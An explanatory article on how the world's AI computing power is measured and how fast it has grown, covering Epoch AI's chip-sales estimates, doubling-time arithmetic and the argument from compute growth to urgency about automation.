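# Projected growth of global computing power and the case it is used to make for urgency about automation

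## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The world's computing power grows every year, above all the part that runs artificial intelligence (AI). Writers, forecasters and governments project this growth years or decades ahead and draw a practical conclusion from it: machines will soon do much of the work that people do now, so economies and states have to prepare. Getting from a count of computer chips to a claim about jobs and laws takes several steps, and it is easy to take more than one at a time. When the American journalist Kevin Drum introduced his version in the magazine Mother Jones, for instance, he went straight from the pace of progress in hardware and software to the near arrival of true artificial intelligence. One at a time, the steps are these:

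1. Computing power grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by roughly the same factor every year.
2. This growth will continue.
3. More computing power yields more capable AI.
4. Capable AI replaces human work.
5. So societies need economic and political change now.

The people who use this argument want different things. Some want governments to redistribute income because they fear the future Drum described in Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), where a few very rich people own all the robots and much of the world is permanently out of work. Some want states to prepare for AI much stronger than today's because they expect its dangers to arrive before the laws and institutions that could contain them. Some governments want more data centres, the large halls of networked computers where AI runs. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Starmer government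 cited a projected surge in demand for computing power to justify its plan to build more of it in the UK.

Someone could accept every claim about chips and AI and still not know which of these programmes to support. The programmes also depend on different steps in the argument. The case for data centres hardly depends on the claim that AI replaces human work, since it is enough that people want to use more AI. This case is also partly self-fulfilling, because a government that builds data centres because of the projection helps to make it come true.

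### Where the argument can break

Any step in the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. Past growth in computing power has been measured, but its continuation is a forecast. How computing power affects AI is an engineering question, how AI affects jobs is an economic one, and how governments should respond is a political one. Chip sales data are weak evidence on all three, even if they show rapid growth.

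People who doubt the conclusion reject different steps of the argument. In Mother Jones' *Is Our Robot Future Really All That Speculative Anymore?* (2014), Drum sorted the doubters into four rough groups. One group accepts the past growth but expects Moore's Law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to break down before computers are powerful enough. Another group would grant any amount of computing power but still deny that it amounts to intelligence, because they believe the human brain does something that silicon and software can never copy.

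A more straightforward reason to doubt the link between computing power and capability is that AI also depends on data, algorithms (the procedures that a computer follows) and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call the computing power used to make an AI model only "a high-level proxy" for what the model can do. This concession carries some weight because they argue for governing AI through its computing power, and count the amount used among the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact. They also note that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less computing power, so AI could become more capable even if the growth in computing power stalled.

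A system that passes a test may still be a poor replacement for an employee. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Even a useful system may not replace anyone. The report's definition of a job's "exposure" to AI covers both automation, where AI takes over tasks, and augmentation, where it helps a worker do them, so a forecast that most jobs will be highly exposed does not imply that most jobs will disappear.

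Even if everyone agreed that machines were about to replace a great deal of human work, the question of what to do, and when, would still be open. Bengio and colleagues call the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early can entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The authors make no policy recommendations, which seems right for a review of evidence, because the choice depends on how much a society minds each kind of mistake.

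Strong evidence for the first step of the argument adds only a little support for the last. Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If perfect data on chip sales made the first step certain, that chance would rise only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% is made up, and someone more confident in the later steps would get a higher result. The conclusion could also be true even if a step fails, because a government may have good reasons to redistribute income that have nothing to do with computers.

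### Compute, FLOP and AI chips

People in the field shorten "computational resources" to *compute*. Bengio and colleagues point out that the word refers both to the hardware and to a measure of how many calculations it can perform. In the argument above, it means computing power or the number of calculations done with it. Compute is comparable to electricity, which a factory buys by the unit and can use to make almost anything. Nobody can tell from the electricity bill alone whether the products were any good.

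Calculations are counted in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point, roughly what a pocket calculator does to work out 3.2 × 1.7. The name comes from the way computers store such numbers, which resembles scientific notation. For example, 3.14 becomes the whole number 314 plus the position of the decimal point. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", so under EU law merely storing such a number also counts.

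*FLOP/s* is the number of these operations that a machine does per second. FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people often confuse them, partly because the plural "FLOPs" looks like "FLOP/s". The UK government's roadmap explains an exaFLOP as 10¹⁸ calculations per second, while its evidence annex (UK government, 2025) uses exaFLOPs for the total number of operations that went into making a model.

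*AI chips* are processors that do enormous numbers of simple operations at the same time. An ordinary computer's central processor can handle a wider variety of tasks, but AI chips are better suited to the calculations behind modern AI, which consist mostly of such simple operations. The most common AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers originally designed for drawing images. Google has its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

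The usual yardstick is the H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia, which does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, which have fewer bits, so a speed means little without the precision. Analysts express the computing power of other chips in *H100-equivalents*. The UK government illustrates the speed by imagining a billion people with calculators, each doing one calculation per second. They would need about eleven and a half days to do what one H100 does in a second.

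### Training and inference

AI developers use compute for training and inference. *Training* produces the model, the program at the core of an AI system. A training algorithm runs the model on huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its errors. *Inference* is running the finished model to get output, which a language model produces in *tokens*, short pieces of text. Training happens once and takes far more compute than producing a single output, but a heavily used model can still use more compute for inference in total than for training.

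*Training compute* is a total, so it is measured in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* as the number of operations used to train the final version of a system, excluding experiments and abandoned attempts. One way to estimate it is to multiply speed by time. A thousand H100s running at full speed for ten days, or 864,000 seconds, would do 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 864,000 operations, or about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true figure would be lower.

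Training and inference matter to different steps of the argument. Compute for training affects how capable the best model is, while compute for inference affects how many copies of it can work at once. Even a very capable model would replace few workers if the world's chips could run only a few hundred copies. Bengio and colleagues report that reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when they use more compute on each one, so inference compute can affect capability too. Training and inference also compete for chips, since many chips can be used for either.

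### Stock, additions and doubling times

Growth rates for AI compute can describe either the installed stock or additions to it, and the two are easy to confuse. The *installed stock* is all the AI computing power that exists at a given time. It is equivalent to many millions of H100s, judging by the chip sales in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *Additions* are the new AI computing power that companies sell or install in a quarter or a year.

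Drum's comparison is better than the textbook one of a bath and a tap because it also includes exponential growth. As a forum post, *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*, retells it, someone fills an empty Lake Michigan by adding one fluid ounce of water, then two ounces eighteen months later, four ounces eighteen months after that, and so on. The lake is the stock and the pours are the additions. After three pours the lake holds 7 ounces, and the next pour adds 8. Every pour is slightly larger than all the earlier ones together, so the lake bed looks dry for decades and then the last few pours add nearly all the water.

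While the pours keep doubling, the lake nearly doubles on the same schedule. If the pace changes, the two growth rates differ. For example, if the fifth pour is 12 ounces instead of 16, the pours grow by a factor of 1.5, from 8 to 12, while the lake grows by a factor of 1.8, from 15 to 27. In 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, the world's stock of AI compute also grew somewhat faster than the additions did.

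Either kind of growth can appear as a yearly factor or as a *doubling time*, and converting between them takes one line of algebra. If a quantity multiplies by *g* every year, it has multiplied by *g*ᵗ after *t* years. It has doubled when *g*ᵗ = 2, which happens after ln 2 / ln *g* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. With *g* = 2.5, the formula gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. An earlier Epoch AI trend, which starts in 2022, has growth of 3.3× a year, which gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or about 7 months. Epoch AI presents the 3.3× as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so this is also a rate for additions. The formula *g* = 2^(12/*T*) converts a doubling time of *T* months back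 to the yearly factor.

Growth of 2.5× a year is an increase of 150%, though it is often mistaken for 250%. Another common mistake is to estimate the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. This shortcut, familiar from savings accounts, is accurate enough at 3% or 5%, but at 150% it gives 0.47 years, or less than six months, when the correct answer is about nine months.

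Whether additions double every seven months or every nine makes a fourfold difference over five years. If each rate lasted that long, additions would grow about 390-fold at the faster rate (3.3× a year) and about 98-fold at the slower one (2.5× a year).

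## How computing power is counted

Any figure for the world's computing power is an estimate, usually a number of devices multiplied by the speed of each. Nobody meters computing power the way utilities meter electricity, so there are no readings to add up. The companies that own AI chips seldom publish how many they have or how busy those chips are, and the companies that sell them seldom publish exact sales.

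Martin Hilbert and Priscila López applied this method to all computers in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They counted each kind of device separately, from pocket calculators and games consoles to supercomputers. For 2007 they estimated 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second on general-purpose computers. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but if it were, about 6,400 H100s would match that total. For the argument about automation, it makes more sense to count AI chips alone, because most of the devices in a count like this are in homes and pockets, where nobody runs large AI models on them.

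### From revenue to H100-equivalents

The main public count of AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers the largest designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, the biggest seller, the procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes down to four steps:

1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing, and subtract 1% to 5% for software and cloud services.
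2. Split the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about the sales of each.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.
4. Multiply the number of chips by the speed of one chip relative to an H100.

For example, Nvidia's B300 became the company's best-selling AI chip in late 2025. Epoch AI puts its sales for the third quarter of that year at about $23.3 billion and its price at $43,000 per chip, which works out to 541,000 chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they add 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

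The price is the least certain number in this calculation. Nvidia does not publish one, and it sells most of these chips in racks of 72 whose price also covers networking and other parts. Epoch AI considers $38,000 to $49,000 plausible for the B300. The same revenue would mean 612,000 chips sold at the low price or 475,000 at the high price.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide a good check on Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 6 million Blackwells (the newer generation that includes the B300) outside China through October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model has 4.3 million Hoppers, which is slightly high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is about 15% low. If every Blackwell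 counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Huang's is 11.5 million. The 7% gap is small for an estimate based only on financial accounts and press reports.

Other companies' chips are harder to count. Google designs its TPUs largely for its own data centres and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so they have no market price. Epoch AI infers Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts. It then estimates the price of each chip by working out the manufacturing cost from the cost of the parts and adding Broadcom's profit. With a gross margin of 60%, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's median estimate for the TPU v7 is $12,000, but one semiconductor research firm puts the price at $8,000. If that firm is right, the same spending bought 50% more chips.

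The largest error so far was in the count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from satellite data, company statements and analysts' reports that about 2.5 million existed. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the actual number, but a Trainium2 is only about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the error came to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total that Epoch AI had just published. Estimates for Huawei's Ascend AI chips differ even more. For 2025 the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI favors the SemiAnalysis figure, partly because the government may have counted only chips made entirely in China. The choice between the two figures has little effect on the world total.

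Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. The total should be more accurate because some errors cancel out, though a mistake about Nvidia's prices would directly affect it. The count omits chips designed by Meta, Microsoft and several start-ups, as well as consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chip families provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, so the true total is probably a little higher than the published one.

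### Sold and running

The first version of the count, in January 2026, came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents but included only part of the last quarter of 2025. Using later data, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of that year at about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 and puts them at roughly 40% of the world's supply. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips make 8.5 million, which implies a total of about 21 million. The two totals are consistent, but both come from the same organisation, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

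A chip that has been sold may not be running yet, because it first needs a building, power, cooling and a network. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before the chip reaches a data centre, for instance when it sells to a company that builds servers. Epoch AI therefore estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

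A three-month delay makes a large difference only because the stock grows so fast. A stock that triples in a year grows about 1.32-fold (3^(1/4)) in a quarter, so three months earlier it was 24% smaller. If the stock grew by 3% a year, the same delay would hardly matter. When growth is steady, a constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, because it only moves the curve to the right. If the delay got longer, for example because data centres had to wait for power, running capacity would grow more slowly than sales.

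Failed and retired chips make much less difference to the total. Epoch AI does not subtract them, although Nvidia's chips probably last three to six years. All the chips in its database from 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so even if none of them were still in use, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by 8%.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6× a year. Six months at that pace would multiply the stock at the end of 2025 by √2.6, or about 1.6, and bring total sales to roughly 32 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but recent shipments make it plausible. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

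The companies people usually have in mind when they worry about automation probably held less than half of this hardware at the end of 2025, even counting the leading AI divisions of Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at that time. The remaining hardware does other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Dividing the entire stock by the compute that one artificial worker needs assumes that all these other uses will stop.

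According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China.

### Precision

Epoch AI's H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, because AI companies now widely use them for inference and training. The usual figure for an H100, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is its speed on 16-bit numbers, and it is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Most other chips also double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so the ratio between two chips' speeds is usually the same at both lengths.

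One exception is the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon. It reportedly does 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it equivalent to 0.26 H100s. Epoch AI also cites reports that it does 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make it equivalent to 0.35 H100s, about a third more. The difference may not be real, since both speeds come from press reports.

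US export controls use a measure called *total processing performance*, which depends less on the choice of precision. It is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the precision in bits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, uses it to compare chips with the legal limits. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 320 × 16 = 5,120. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score at both precisions.

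The choice of precision matters most for Chinese government totals, which are usually given in exaFLOP/s at 32 bits. In October 2023 the government set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s of national computing power by 2025. An H100 does about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so reaching the target would take about 4.5 million of them. Someone who mistakenly used the H100's 16-bit speed would get 300,000. Neither result is comparable with Epoch AI's count, because the Chinese total includes ordinary servers.

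### Gigawatts

Companies often describe their data centres by electric power instead of computing power. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed the total power capacity of the data centres it rents. Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which ones OpenAI had at the time.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
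|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 | about 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 400,000 | about 670,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million | about 890,000 |

A gigawatt supported nearly 80% more computing power in 2025 than in 2023 because newer chips do more with the same electricity. So a forecast in gigawatts understates the growth in computing power, and a fixed conversion rate goes out of date within a year or two. The rate also depends on the type of chip. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or about 640,000 per gigawatt. This is low because the site uses Trainium2 chips, which need more electricity than Nvidia's latest chips to run at the same speed.

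Power figures also differ in what they cover. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips in the January 2026 count needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. This is the maximum draw of the chips alone. A data centre draws about twice as much because it also powers cooling and other equipment, so the total was more than 20 gigawatts. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, which is for whole data centres, by the 10 gigawatts for chips would overstate OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at almost a fifth, when Epoch AI estimates 10% to 15%.

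### Counting agents

The argument about automation depends less on how many operations chips can perform per second than on how much useful work they can do. *Agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program, now do much of this work. Their speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch from memory the model's parameters (the numbers that store the strengths of its connections) and its record of the text so far. If fetching takes longer than the calculation, the arithmetic units sit idle.

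Agents make the problem worse because they work with so much text. When Epoch AI modelled demand for computing power, it assumed that an ordinary request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For agents it assumed 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input and the same output. A chip has to keep the record for every agent it serves, so it can run out of memory space long before its arithmetic capacity is fully used. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on the hardware for running agents, points out that the usual model of chip performance misses this limit. That model includes only arithmetic speed and the speed of reading from memory, but a system short of memory space can leave both underused.

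The benchmark AA-AgentPerf, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays the work of real coding agents on a system and measures how many can run at once, per megawatt of power, without becoming too slow. In the first results, which Forkast reported, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200. The newer chip's rated 8-bit speed per watt is only about 1.3 times as high.

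AMD's MI355X shows the mismatch more clearly. It has almost the same 8-bit speed and maximum power draw as the B300, the chip in the GB300 rack, so Epoch AI's count treats the two as equal. In the benchmark, the AMD system ran 3,551 agents per megawatt, about one twenty-sixth of the Nvidia result. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the AMD system had eight chips instead of 72 and Artificial Analysis set it up without AMD, which might have achieved a better result.

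Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index to capture such differences between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with the sales data and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. The average unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

The 4.6× figure is more relevant to the claim that AI will replace workers, because it is closer to the amount of work that machines could do. But it is less reliable, because a chip's peak speed is fixed, while the number of agents it can run depends on the model, the software, the length of the text and how long users are willing to wait. Better software can raise that number quickly, without new chips. The figure also does not indicate how much compute is available for training, which puts different demands on the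 hardware.

### The training compute of one model

The compute behind a single model is easier to pin down, at least when its developer publishes some details. One method counts the operations that the training requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token of text. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, the formula should count only those parameters.

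The other method multiplies speed by time, as in the earlier example of a thousand H100s, and corrects for idle chips:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, to try both methods. It trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time, which is 1.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, and a utilisation of around 40%. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the second method gives 1.1 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second estimate is about 17% higher, possibly because some of the chip time went to work outside the main training run. Without the adjustment for utilisation, it would have been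 nearly three times the first.

Developers of the most advanced models now rarely publish such details, so estimates for these models are much rougher. The largest training run in Epoch AI's key findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models may have used more. The 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025 could repeat that run in about 22 hours if they could all be connected and run at 40% utilisation.

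## How fast it has grown, and why the published rates differ

Computing was getting cheaper for decades before anyone designed a chip for AI. People usually call this trend Moore's law, although Gordon Moore was describing how many transistors (tiny electronic switches) manufacturers could fit economically on one chip. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that this number had been doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers stayed close to that pace for decades, though nothing in physics guarantees it. The number of transistors alone doesn't determine a chip's speed or price. Designers can use extra transistors for memory instead of arithmetic, and a chip with twice as many may cost more.

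For the argument about automation, the price of computing matters more than the number of transistors, but there is less good data on it. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found "a surprising dearth of quantitative research". The sources they found suggest that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s. That is growth of 35% a year, or more than six billion-fold over 75 years. In the 2010s the doubling time lengthened to between three and five years.

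The slowdown of the 2010s looks worse at some levels of numerical precision than at others. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, offered just 5% more 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar than its predecessor from 2017. But AI developers had found that they could use shorter numbers, which let Nvidia's newest chips train models two to three times as fast as was possible in 2017. Lohn and Musser warned that this source of progress would soon run low, because numbers can be shortened only so far.

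AI chips have since improved faster than the long-run average. Epoch AI estimates that their price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar, grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate is limited evidence for a trend because it covers only three years and one big change of chip generation.

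### The current rates

Even 49% a year is far below the growth rates usually quoted for AI compute, because those rates also include the effect of spending more money. Most of them come from Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also provides one for the largest machines. It covers about 500 systems and fits a trend to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started running.

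| What grows | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, all computers | since the 1940s | 1.35× | 2.3 years | Lohn and Musser |
| Compute per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.5× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Additions | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Additions | 2023 | about 6× | under 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Additions | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
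| Installed stock | 2025 | about 3× | under 8 months | Epoch AI |
| Installed stock | year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | under 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Largest AI data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | Epoch AI (2026) |

These rates can all be true because they measure different things over different periods. Total chip sales can grow 2.5× a year while one company's computing power grows faster, if that company gets a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. The largest data centre can also outgrow total sales if companies put more of their chips in one place. The largest had 80,000 H100-equivalents in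 August 2024 and 1.5 million by November 2026. These differences cannot last forever, because a company's or data centre's share of the world's chips cannot keep rising indefinitely.

### How a stock outgrows its additions

The stock tripled in 2025 even though additions grew less than threefold. This is a delayed effect of the surge in 2023, when demand for chips jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. For example, suppose a country owns 20 AI chips and bought 10 of them this year. Next year its purchases jump sixfold, and after that they grow by 2.5× a year.

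| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 20 | |
| 2 | 60 | 6× | 80 | 4× |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5× | 230 | 2.88× |
| 4 | 375 | 2.5× | 605 | 2.63× |
| 5 | 938 | 2.5× | 1,543 | 2.55× |

In the year of the surge, the stock grows more slowly than the additions because it still includes the chips from before. Afterwards it grows faster. By then most of the stock is less than a year old, and the next batch of chips is 2.5 times as large as the last one. The general rule, if no chips retire, is

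growth of stock = 1 + *g* × *r*

where *g* is the growth factor of the additions and *r* is the share of the stock that arrived in the past year. The two growth rates are equal when *r* = 1 − 1/*g*, which is 60% for *g* = 2.5. If the share of new chips is higher than that, the stock outgrows the additions until the share falls back to 60%.

The same thing happened to the world's stock. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023 and 5.3 million in 2024, so about 77% of the stock at the end of 2024 was less than a year old. Epoch AI estimates that additions grew 2.7× in 2025, which means the stock roughly tripled (1 + 2.7 × 0.77 ≈ 3.1). By the end of 2025, the share of new chips had fallen to about 67%. With additions growing at 2.5×, the same calculation gives stock growth of 2.7×, close to the 2.6× that Epoch AI estimates for the year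 to mid-2026.

Most of the decline in the stock's growth rate, from 3× to 2.6×, is arithmetic rather than evidence that the AI boom is fading. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in additions to the stock has dropped further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any such drop could also be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

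### What drives training compute

The training compute of leading language models has grown faster than anything else in the table that covers more than a year. A developer can increase it by spending more on hardware, getting more computing power per dollar, or running the hardware longer.

Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9× a year while their performance rose 2.5×, so performance per dollar rose about 1.3×. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year. Multiplying the three gives

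1.9 × 1.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.5

This is less than the measured 5× a year and below 4×, the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval. Part of the gap probably comes from government supercomputers, which are in the sample but did not train the leading language models. The performance of the top company-owned systems rose 2.7× a year, and 2.7 × 1.4 is about 3.8. Developers have also started doing some training with 8-bit numbers, a gain that Pilz and colleagues' main trend leaves out because it uses 16-bit speeds throughout.

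Because the factors multiply, logarithms give a fair comparison of their contributions. On that basis, hardware spending accounts for about 52% of the 3.5× growth, longer runs for 27% and better price-performance for 21%. But longer runs also cost money, because they occupy an expensive machine for more of its useful life. If they count as spending, the cost of a training run grew about 2.7× a year (1.9 × 1.4), and spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth. Better price-performance, including the gains from Moore's law, accounts for the rest.

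In the same paper, Pilz and colleagues split the 2.5× growth in performance into 1.6× more chips and 1.6× more performance per chip. Technology accounts for less than the half that this split suggests, because the faster chips were also more expensive. If total cost rose 1.9× and the number of chips 1.6×, each chip cost about 1.2× more every year, so buyers paid for part of the extra speed.

Spending also explains more than half of the growth in the world's additions of computing power. Capital expenditure by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has been growing about 70% a year. If AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have historically, additions should grow about 2.2× a year (1.7 × 1.3). With the more recent improvement of 49% a year, they should grow 2.5×, which matches the measured rate. The match is partly luck, because this spending also pays for buildings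 and other equipment.

Spending by individual companies has grown even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. A trend that depends this much on larger budgets is more fragile than one that comes from better chips, because it continues only while companies can keep raising money.

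### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

An earlier trend was much faster but did not last. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing about 11.5× a year. It increased more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that, as long as the trend continued, it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities", which is much like the argument about automation.

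Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and looked at what would happen if it continued. Lohn and Musser made the most detailed case that it could not continue, by extending the trend line and calculating the cost.

They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and it cost about $450 on Google's TPUs if the chips ran at full speed. By the end of 2021, the largest model on the trend line would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which cost more than $450 million. From there the cost rises very quickly:

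- by October 2022, it matches the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory;
- by May 2023, it matches the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson;
- by October 2024, it passes $450 billion, the modern equivalent of a year of the Apollo programme;
- by June 2026, it exceeds the GDP of the United States.

Cheaper computing would have made little difference. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of one model would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June; if it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. Halving the price of compute pays for only one more doubling in the amount used, which takes 3.4 months on this trend.

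Lohn and Musser also checked whether there would be enough chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, 28 million of them from Nvidia. On that estimate, a single model on the trend line would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. The estimate was far too high, as they suspected. Epoch AI's sales data has fewer than a million Nvidia AI chips for 2022. But the error makes little difference to the argument, because a 36-fold overestimate is about five doublings, and correcting it makes the trend end only a year and a half sooner.

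Lohn and Musser's third reason was that large models have to run on many chips at once, which sit idle for some of the time while results pass between them. Megatron-Turing, a language model from 2021, used 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread across 280 of them. Lohn and Musser considered this coordination problem arguably the main obstacle to further growth. It turned out to be a much smaller obstacle than they feared. By March 2025 the AI company xAI had 200,000 chips in Colossus, its supercomputer in Memphis.

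### What happened afterwards

The trend had begun to break before OpenAI published it. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released two and a half years later, in 2020, used about 600,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is one doubling over a period in which a 3.4-month pace would have produced about nine. GPT-3 falls less far short of Lohn and Musser's trend line, which runs well below AlphaGo Zero. It took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, while the line had reached 20,000.

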